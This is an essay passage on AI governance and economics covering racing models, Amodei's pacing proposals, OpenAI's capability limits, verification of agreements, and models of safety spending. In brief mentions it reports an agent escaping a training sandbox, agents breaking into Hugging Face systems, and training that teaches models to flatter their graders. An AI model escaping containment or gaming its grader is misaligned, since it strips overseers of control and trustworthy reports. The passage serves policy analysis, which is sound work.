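Adoption targets carry a risk because they are measured by the number of AI installations. An official who has to meet such a target has good reason to install a post filter quickly but little reason to keep the clerks who could replace it, since clerks cost money and don't count towards the target. The government could fix this by also measuring whether the service improved and whether staff could still run it without AI.

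### Three objections

Rules can deny people benefits. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI will matter most for patients who would otherwise get no care, and ASCO AI in Oncology notes that about a third of Americans live in areas where health care is hard to reach. Without an AI prescription, these people's illnesses may go untreated, so regulators should compare the harm from the AI's mistakes with the harm from no treatment, rather than with the work of an ideal doctor. This is a strong argument against a ban on AI prescribing, but it supports permission in stages, which gives some patients the benefit at once. The argument hardly applies to nudification, because the EU's ban exempts medical uses and images made with consent.

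Critics also say that rules protect established companies. If meeting a rule costs £200,000 whatever a company's size, that is 20% of revenue for a firm that earns £1 million and 0.02% for one that earns £1 billion. The EU addresses this by lightening the burden on smaller firms, and its amendment extends several of these concessions to medium-sized ones. But small firms can do great harm with AI. As Shultz and colleagues point out, the EU's strictest rules for online platforms apply only to the largest, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites. Exemptions make more sense for paperwork than for the prohibition itself. Established professions benefit from rules too. Utah's doctors stand to lose work to AI, which is a reason to seek independent evidence as well as their opinion, though their concerns may still be right.

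The remaining objection is that rules push AI use elsewhere. This is largely true of fake images and data centres, because a picture or a computing task can cross a border in a second, but much less true of prescriptions, hiring and schools, where the patient, the job and the classroom stay under the government's jurisdiction. Rules on use are therefore weakest against criminals with open-weight models and strongest in the institutions where dependence on AI builds up.

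### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and lead to hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas can force companies to hand over documents without a new law, so Congress may learn more about AI products well before it regulates them.

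*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. Legislators may take this as a sign that regulation is politically safe, even if most voters were voting on other issues.

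President Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Republicans who wrote the report on Chinese models will lose their chairmanships, and it is unclear whether their successors will take up its proposals. Most American measures restricting AI's use so far, including Utah's staged permissions and California's chatbot law, come from states and cities, but it is unclear how much freedom the states will keep. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal law could replace state rules with stricter or weaker ones.

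## Competition between developers and proposals to slow down

Developers can slow AI down without waiting for a law, but a company that does so alone may lose customers and investors to a less careful competitor. Companies may therefore train and release models sooner than they think wise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for this haste: companies prefer to get the benefits early, much of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and each company wants to win. An agreement between competitors to slow down would remove the last reason but leave much of the other two.

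### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

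Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 each know neither their own capability nor the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.8 = 0.476. The other team then does better by cutting its safety too, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5. Neither goes further, because a cut to 0.4 would lower its expected value from 0.25 to 0.238. The chance of disaster has then risen from 10% to 50%, and both teams are worse off than when they started.

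The general result comes from the same comparison. A very small cut in safety, *d*, raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also costs the team *d*/*n*, because it wins one time in *n* and its AI is then less safe. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If µ is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

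| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

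Knowledge about capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to tell when it needs to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the hostility between teams, which is 1 when they are fully hostile. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival will therefore choose a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2 and would prefer that to losing.

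These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and the teams can't make agreements, whereas real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a slower pace. Knowing a rival's progress may therefore be harmful when companies can only race, but helpful when they are trying to keep an agreement.

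There is also some evidence from an experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position. It found that they respond mainly to position, and that falling behind leads them to develop unsafely. If companies behave the same way, the most worrying developers may be those that have fallen behind.

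### When better safety techniques make developers go faster

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues have studied a related problem, the *safety-performance trade-off*. A developer with a better safety technique can make the same product safer, or build a more powerful one and give up some of the added safety, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Suppose a company can earn £1 billion by launching a model slowly or £1.5 billion by launching it fast, and would lose £5 billion in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 4% if it launches slowly and 20% if it launches fast. The slow launch is worth £0.8 billion after expected losses and the fast one £0.5 billion, so the company launches slowly. The table shows what happens if a new technique reduces both risks by the same proportion.

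| Effect of the technique on both risks | More profitable launch | Resulting chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | Slow | 4% |
| Cuts them by a third | Slow | 2.7% |
| Halves them | Fast | 10% |
| Divides them by five | Fast | 4% |
| Divides them by ten | Fast | 2% |

A technique lowers the risk if it is too weak to change the company's decision, or strong enough to outweigh the risk that the changed decision adds. In this example, the risk rises if the technique divides both risks by more than 1.6 but less than 5. A company with many speeds to choose from might go only a little faster, and the risk would then still fall, but by less than the engineers expected.

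Competition makes the bad result more likely because it increases the reward for speed. If the fast launch were worth £1.7 billion, a technique that cut both risks by slightly more than an eighth would be enough to make the company switch to it, and the chance of disaster would rise from 4% to about 17%. Making the company pay for more of the harm has the opposite effect. If a disaster cost it £20 billion, it would choose the slow launch until a technique divided both risks by 6.4. The fast launch would then carry a risk of about 3%, less than the original 4%.

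Better alignment techniques make any given model safer, but a company may use them to justify training a more capable model or giving it more permissions.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

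*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

The September plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

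Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that the heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed with the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then called the plan a hoax.

The November essay turns the plan into an outline for American legislation, with five principles that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

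- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training or use.
- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
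- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block only releases, not internal use. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

Anthropic has started with weaker versions of some of these measures. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards,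 and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic calls these steps experiments, so it could end them.

Amodei said that no incident caused Anthropic's 14-day training delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone than his company is willing to accept alone, which is close to what the racing model predicts.

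### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November, and the new model may soon make up most of the lost time.

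The waiting period has a larger effect, if companies maintain it. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

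If a developer waits two weeks before using each new model, research continues with the previous one, so the waits don't add up to two weeks per generation. Research runs on models that are two weeks older than they would otherwise be. The loss grows later, when small differences between models have larger effects on the speed of research.

Lifland's figures measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, not how well Anthropic prepares for it. The company says it has used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, often with its own models. Moving 100 people to safety work could matter more than three extra days. But Anthropic could have moved them without delaying the training run, so the delay accounts for only part of the benefit.

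### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

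*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. A perfectly aligned system might accept correction if its target required it to, but people can correct a system only if they can tell when it is wrong. If nobody understands its plans, it could obey every order and people still wouldn't know which orders would be useful.

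OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other training methods mainly put it to use. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores even though they show competitors how its models compare.

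Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's scores and an offer to work together. But Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they hack. A company at the limit could also stop improving its model's text prediction and use the computing power for reinforcement learning instead. That could make alignment worse, because this kind of training can teach a model to please its grader, as it did with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

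These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it as one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed. A larger gap, noted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, is that OpenAI's essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it made a sacrifice for caution when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

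### Whether to trust companies, and whether slowing is enough

Some critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, just after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. A company can gain from regulation that slows its competitors, or from the impression that its product is almost too powerful to sell. The training delay is better evidence of sincerity than a warning, because the company has to give something up. But a company can drop limits it sets for itself, which is why Amodei is asking for a law.

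*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract talented staff and rivals copy them. Leading the field gives Anthropic more influence, but trying to lead also makes others go faster. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. His judgement depends on how much Anthropic spreads safety practices compared with how much it speeds up its rivals, and nobody has measured either.

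Others want development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to 50, although the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is fair if nobody knows where the edge is and a single mistake is fatal. Amodei disputes both conditions because he believes that people can build powerful AI safely and can learn a great deal about the dangers ahead from current models.

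Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, but mainly to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

### The fear of losing to China

Anthropic argues in an essay about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape its rules, and that democracies will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. Amodei gives the same reason for rejecting a pause. But Parekh reports that Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei thinks alignment needs would use up all of it, even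 if the lead were 12 months.

The two ways out are to reach an agreement with China or to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Amodei wants to try both, but they may conflict. In the racing model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, so chip restrictions make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility. The case for them is therefore stronger if they come with a real offer to negotiate.

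### People who see no need to slow down

Others besides Jensen Huang and the officials who dismissed the September plan also see no emergency. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called recursive self-improvement a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly through society also suggests that people will have time to adapt even if invention is not limited.

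Delay also has a downside. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year. A two-month delay would result in about 170,000 more deaths. But if the delay reduced the chance of an AI disaster killing all eight billion people by more than about 0.002 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, on average.

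This is a low bar for anyone who takes the disaster seriously, but someone who thinks it practically impossible will see only the 170,000 deaths. And two months reduce the risk only if people use them well. The strongest evidence against the sceptics is the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that developers sometimes lose control of their agents even before release, though it doesn't show that more capable agents would cause a catastrophe.

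### What an agreement would need to verify

A company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat first. Each proposed limit needs a different kind of check.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | Records of which model did which work | Calling capability research "safety work" |
| Perplexity | The model's score on a secret text that all companies share | Adding abilities through reinforcement learning |
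| Computing power for AI research | Chips, electricity use and records of what ran | Using a hidden data centre |
| Capability thresholds with matching safeguards | Test results and the evidence behind them | Choosing easy tests |

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips and electricity are easier to measure than an AI system's abilities. But better methods let a company do more with the same computing power, so the cap would have to fall over time to slow progress by the same amount.

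Inspectors also need to convince people who can't see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had been most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and described what was missing. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a competitor reading the report would have to trust METR's judgement. An agreement would work better if inspectors only had to answer narrow questions, such as whether a company used a certain model before a certain date, because they could publish the answers without revealing any research.

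How quickly inspectors catch cheating matters as much as whether they catch it. In the earlier example, where each of two countries would discover the other's cheating after one year, restraint was worthwhile for a country that valued next year's points at least half as much as this year's. If discovery took two years, the country would have to value them at least 71% as much, and if it took four, 84%. Evaluators embedded in a company could shorten that time, but not for a project they don't know exists.

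Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support, since companies that jointly delay their products may look like a cartel. A government can also impose penalties, which companies can't easily impose on each other. No such authority exists between countries. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The hotline would not reveal a secret training run, so a treaty to slow down would still need inspectors whom both governments would let into their data centres.

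## How to divide spending between safety and capability

If a treaty slowed AI development, developers would have to decide how else to use their computing power, money and staff. They already face a smaller version of this choice every day, because a chip that is being used to train a more capable model can't also be used to test the current one for deception. Governments and charities have to choose too, for instance between paying researchers to align models and paying hospitals to repair their software.

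### A rule for dividing a budget

Let p be the chance of an AI disaster, V the benefit of AI if there is no disaster, and L the loss if there is one. The aim is to make the expected value as large as possible:

expected value = (1 − p)V − pL

Capability spending, *c*, raises V but also raises p. Safety spending, *s*, lowers p by paying for alignment and for safeguards around the model. Resilience spending, *r*, lowers L by helping society withstand harm. The three amounts add up to a fixed budget. Differentiating the formula with respect to each amount gives the benefit of spending one more dollar in that category.

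| Use | Good done by one more dollar | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | (1 − p) × dV/dc − dp/dc × (V + L) | The extra benefit if all goes well, minus the cost of the extra risk |
| Safety | −dp/ds × (V + L) | The fall in risk, times everything a disaster would cost |
| Resilience | −dL/dr × p | The fall in the loss, times the chance of suffering it |

A disaster costs V + L because it brings the loss and also destroys the benefit.

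If the last dollar spent on safety does more good than the last dollar spent on capability, moving a dollar from capability to safety increases the total good done. Each added dollar normally does less good than the one before, so moving money stops helping once the last dollar does equal good in all three uses. A use should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

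In this example, which uses invented figures, a society has £100 billion to divide among capability, safety and resilience. Quadrupling capability spending doubles both the benefit and the chance of disaster. Quadrupling safety spending halves that chance, and quadrupling resilience spending halves the loss from a disaster. All amounts in the table are in billions of pounds.

| Capability, safety, resilience | p | V | L | Expected value | Good done by one more billion in each use |
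|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 3, 2 | 9.7% | 1,057 | 1,581 | 803 | 4, 42, 38 |
| 85, 10, 5 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 3.2% | 907 | 707 | 856 | 6, 1, 1 |

In the top row, another billion spent on safety does about eleven times as much good as another billion spent on capability. The bottom row has the lowest risk, but the lost benefit outweighs the added safety.

The best division depends on the size of the loss and on who bears it. If the loss were ten times as large, the best division would be about 64% for capability, 19% for safety and 17% for resilience. A company that kept the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the original loss would choose about 91.3%, 7.5% and 1.2%. It would spend a quarter less on safety and three-quarters less on resilience than is best for society at the original loss. The company still has a strong reason to prevent a disaster,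 which would destroy its own profits, but little reason to reduce losses that fall on other people.

### How much risk growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, holds safety fixed and asks how much capability is worth having. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

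yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. An American year of life is worth about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so the value is about 6. The risk therefore costs 6% a year and the growth is worth 10%, so AI is worth using. If the risk were 2% a year, it would cost 12%, and people should stop at once.

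As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to extra consumption, so eventually they should stop even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year. When they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% total risk of extinction.

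Jones also considers a single gamble at the start. If extra consumption loses its appeal at the faster rate, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being then has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%. A longer life and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of benefit, so neither loses value as people get richer.

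These results depend heavily on a choice about well-being that nobody can settle by measurement. They also assume that waiting does not make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further, and then decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much consumption people should give up to make it safer. The main calculation counts only people already alive.

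American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. This is a ceiling, because spending that much is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk. For comparison, Jones roughly estimates that Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of people in the United States who caught it or were exposed to it. The country gave up nearly 4% of its output in response.

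To allow for spending that works imperfectly, Jones uses a formula that amounts to

remaining risk = D(1 − f) + D × f × (1 − k)<sup>y</sup>

D is the risk with no spending, f is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and y is total spending, measured in years of national output. Spending one year's output would remove a fraction k of the removable risk. In the main case, D is 1%, f and k are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. The table shows the recommended spending under Jones's model.

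| Assumption | Best spending each year, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Less spending is justified when it does little to reduce the risk, but also when it is very effective, because a smaller amount is then enough. Jones then tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of combinations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

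These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a year's consumption, about $56,000 a person, would cut each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values the remaining life of someone ten years older at $7.5 million, so the cut is worth about $19,000, far less than it costs. Jones appears to compare income given up over ten years with a value of life counted in single years. If all ten years of lost income count, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. It rises to about 8% of output if the initial risk is 5%, the lower of the median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers.

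Very large spending on safety is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes, but the case for it doesn't depend on much concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They add that arguments based on the far future are unsuitable for a democracy because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

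### Whether faster growth could be safer

So far, capability spending has always raised the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens, even if it raises the danger for a while. A world that already has nuclear weapons and can engineer diseases would still be in danger if technological progress stopped.

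Their basic argument adds up the risk at each level of technology:

total risk = sum of (risk per year at a level × years spent at that level)

Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 40 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance falls to about 10%.

Poor people may accept dangerous technology because they badly need the extra consumption it brings. As people get richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise and later fall as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve. The 2025 version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may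 be high.

The argument requires, among other conditions, that the world eventually become safe, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that the world will become safe, without a strong defence.

The argument also requires all progress to speed up, including progress on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates. Faster growth can then make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. A company that doubles its spending on AI capability while alignment research continues at its old pace is in a similar position, so the argument gives it little support.

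Some risks come from advancing to a new level of technology rather than from staying at one. If training each new model carries its own risk, training it sooner brings the danger forward without changing its size. According to a passage from the later version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases this kind of risk if the danger per year rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

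Finally, richer societies must choose more safety, which they may not do. A commenter on the early draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI system's values are fixed before anyone recognises the danger, safety measures may never come.

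For AI, the balance between these effects depends on what people learn during a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. A year's pause near the start adds only about two percentage points of risk, because early models are not very dangerous, and what researchers learn in that year lowers the later risk enough to cut the total to 40%. But Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, so the scenario isn't evidence that a pause would work this well. It does show that the disagreement is about how much a year of safety research would achieve, since the case for waiting largely disappears if it achieves little.

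### What safety gets now

The best available figures count different things, and none covers all of a company's spending. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power. It covers only one week, relies on Anthropic's own judgment of what counts as safety, and leaves out the computers that serve customers. If research took 70% of a company's computing power, a 6% share of research would be about 4% of the total.

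The figure may also understate the effort that goes into safety. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts uses almost no computing power.

Published papers give a longer record. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports on a project that used a language model to sort 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts.

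| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, two conferences | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The count leaves out blog posts, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, and the boundary between safety and related subjects is unclear. An older count from Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). It used a much wider collection of papers and a different definition of safety, so the difference between 2% and 8.3% doesn't show a trend.

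The topics of safety research have also changed. In 2020, 56% of the safety papers examined in *Whose Safety?* (2026) were about understanding how models work. By 2025 that share had fallen to about a third, and 60% were about attacking models, defending them, limiting their abilities or identifying threats. This shift makes sense now that so many people use the models, but it means that not all of the extra papers were about making models better aligned.

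Figures for staff and money are less informative. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety and security work, which shows a change of direction but not what share of its staff now work on safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, 2026) reports that investment in AI in 2026 is on track to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. Even 1% of that investment would be several billion dollars.

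### The proposal to spend a third

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied this to its research computing, it would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company would instead divide *all* of its computing power, reserving at least 25% for published safety research and at least 70% for customers, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

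A fixed share is practical because outsiders can check it without estimating the chance of a disaster, and a company that meets it knows its competitors must do so too. But the allocation rule gives no reason to expect the right share to be exactly a third. The right share depends on how much the next dollar of safety work achieves, which may fall quickly as spending rises. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of the share. Raising safety's share from 5% to 33% would then make learning only about 1.8 times as fast. That could still be well worth it if the risk is large, but it would be wasteful if there were too few good experiments to run.

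The wording of a pledge matters. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured *to date*, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. A company that had secured 100 units of computing when it made such a pledge would owe 20 units, or 5 a year. If it was using 500 units a year by the end, the 5 units pledged for that year would be 1% of its use.

OpenAI did not keep even this promise in its original form. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible for the work, after both team leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power. In 2023, seven leading companies also promised the White House to prioritise research on AI's risks to society, but they named no amount, so nobody could tell whether they kept that promise.

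### Who gives up the computing power

A company can take the computing power for extra safety work from capability research or from its customers. Gan compares the two options by how much risk each removes per unit of service customers lose.

Computing power for safety research can come from the chips that serve customers or from those used for capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse now but doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be free to serve them once the research is finished. If those chips can switch to serving customers at once, delay does a lot of harm, so the computing power should usually come from customers. If the chips are badly suited to serving customers, delay does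 less harm, and some of the computing power should come from capability research as well.

The answer also depends on how much of its computing power a company uses for capability research. In Gan's main scenario, that share is 50%, and taking computing power for safety from customers costs less than taking it from research. Above 64%, taking it from research costs less, even if every chip can switch immediately. In one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. By this reasoning, that developer should cut capability research first.

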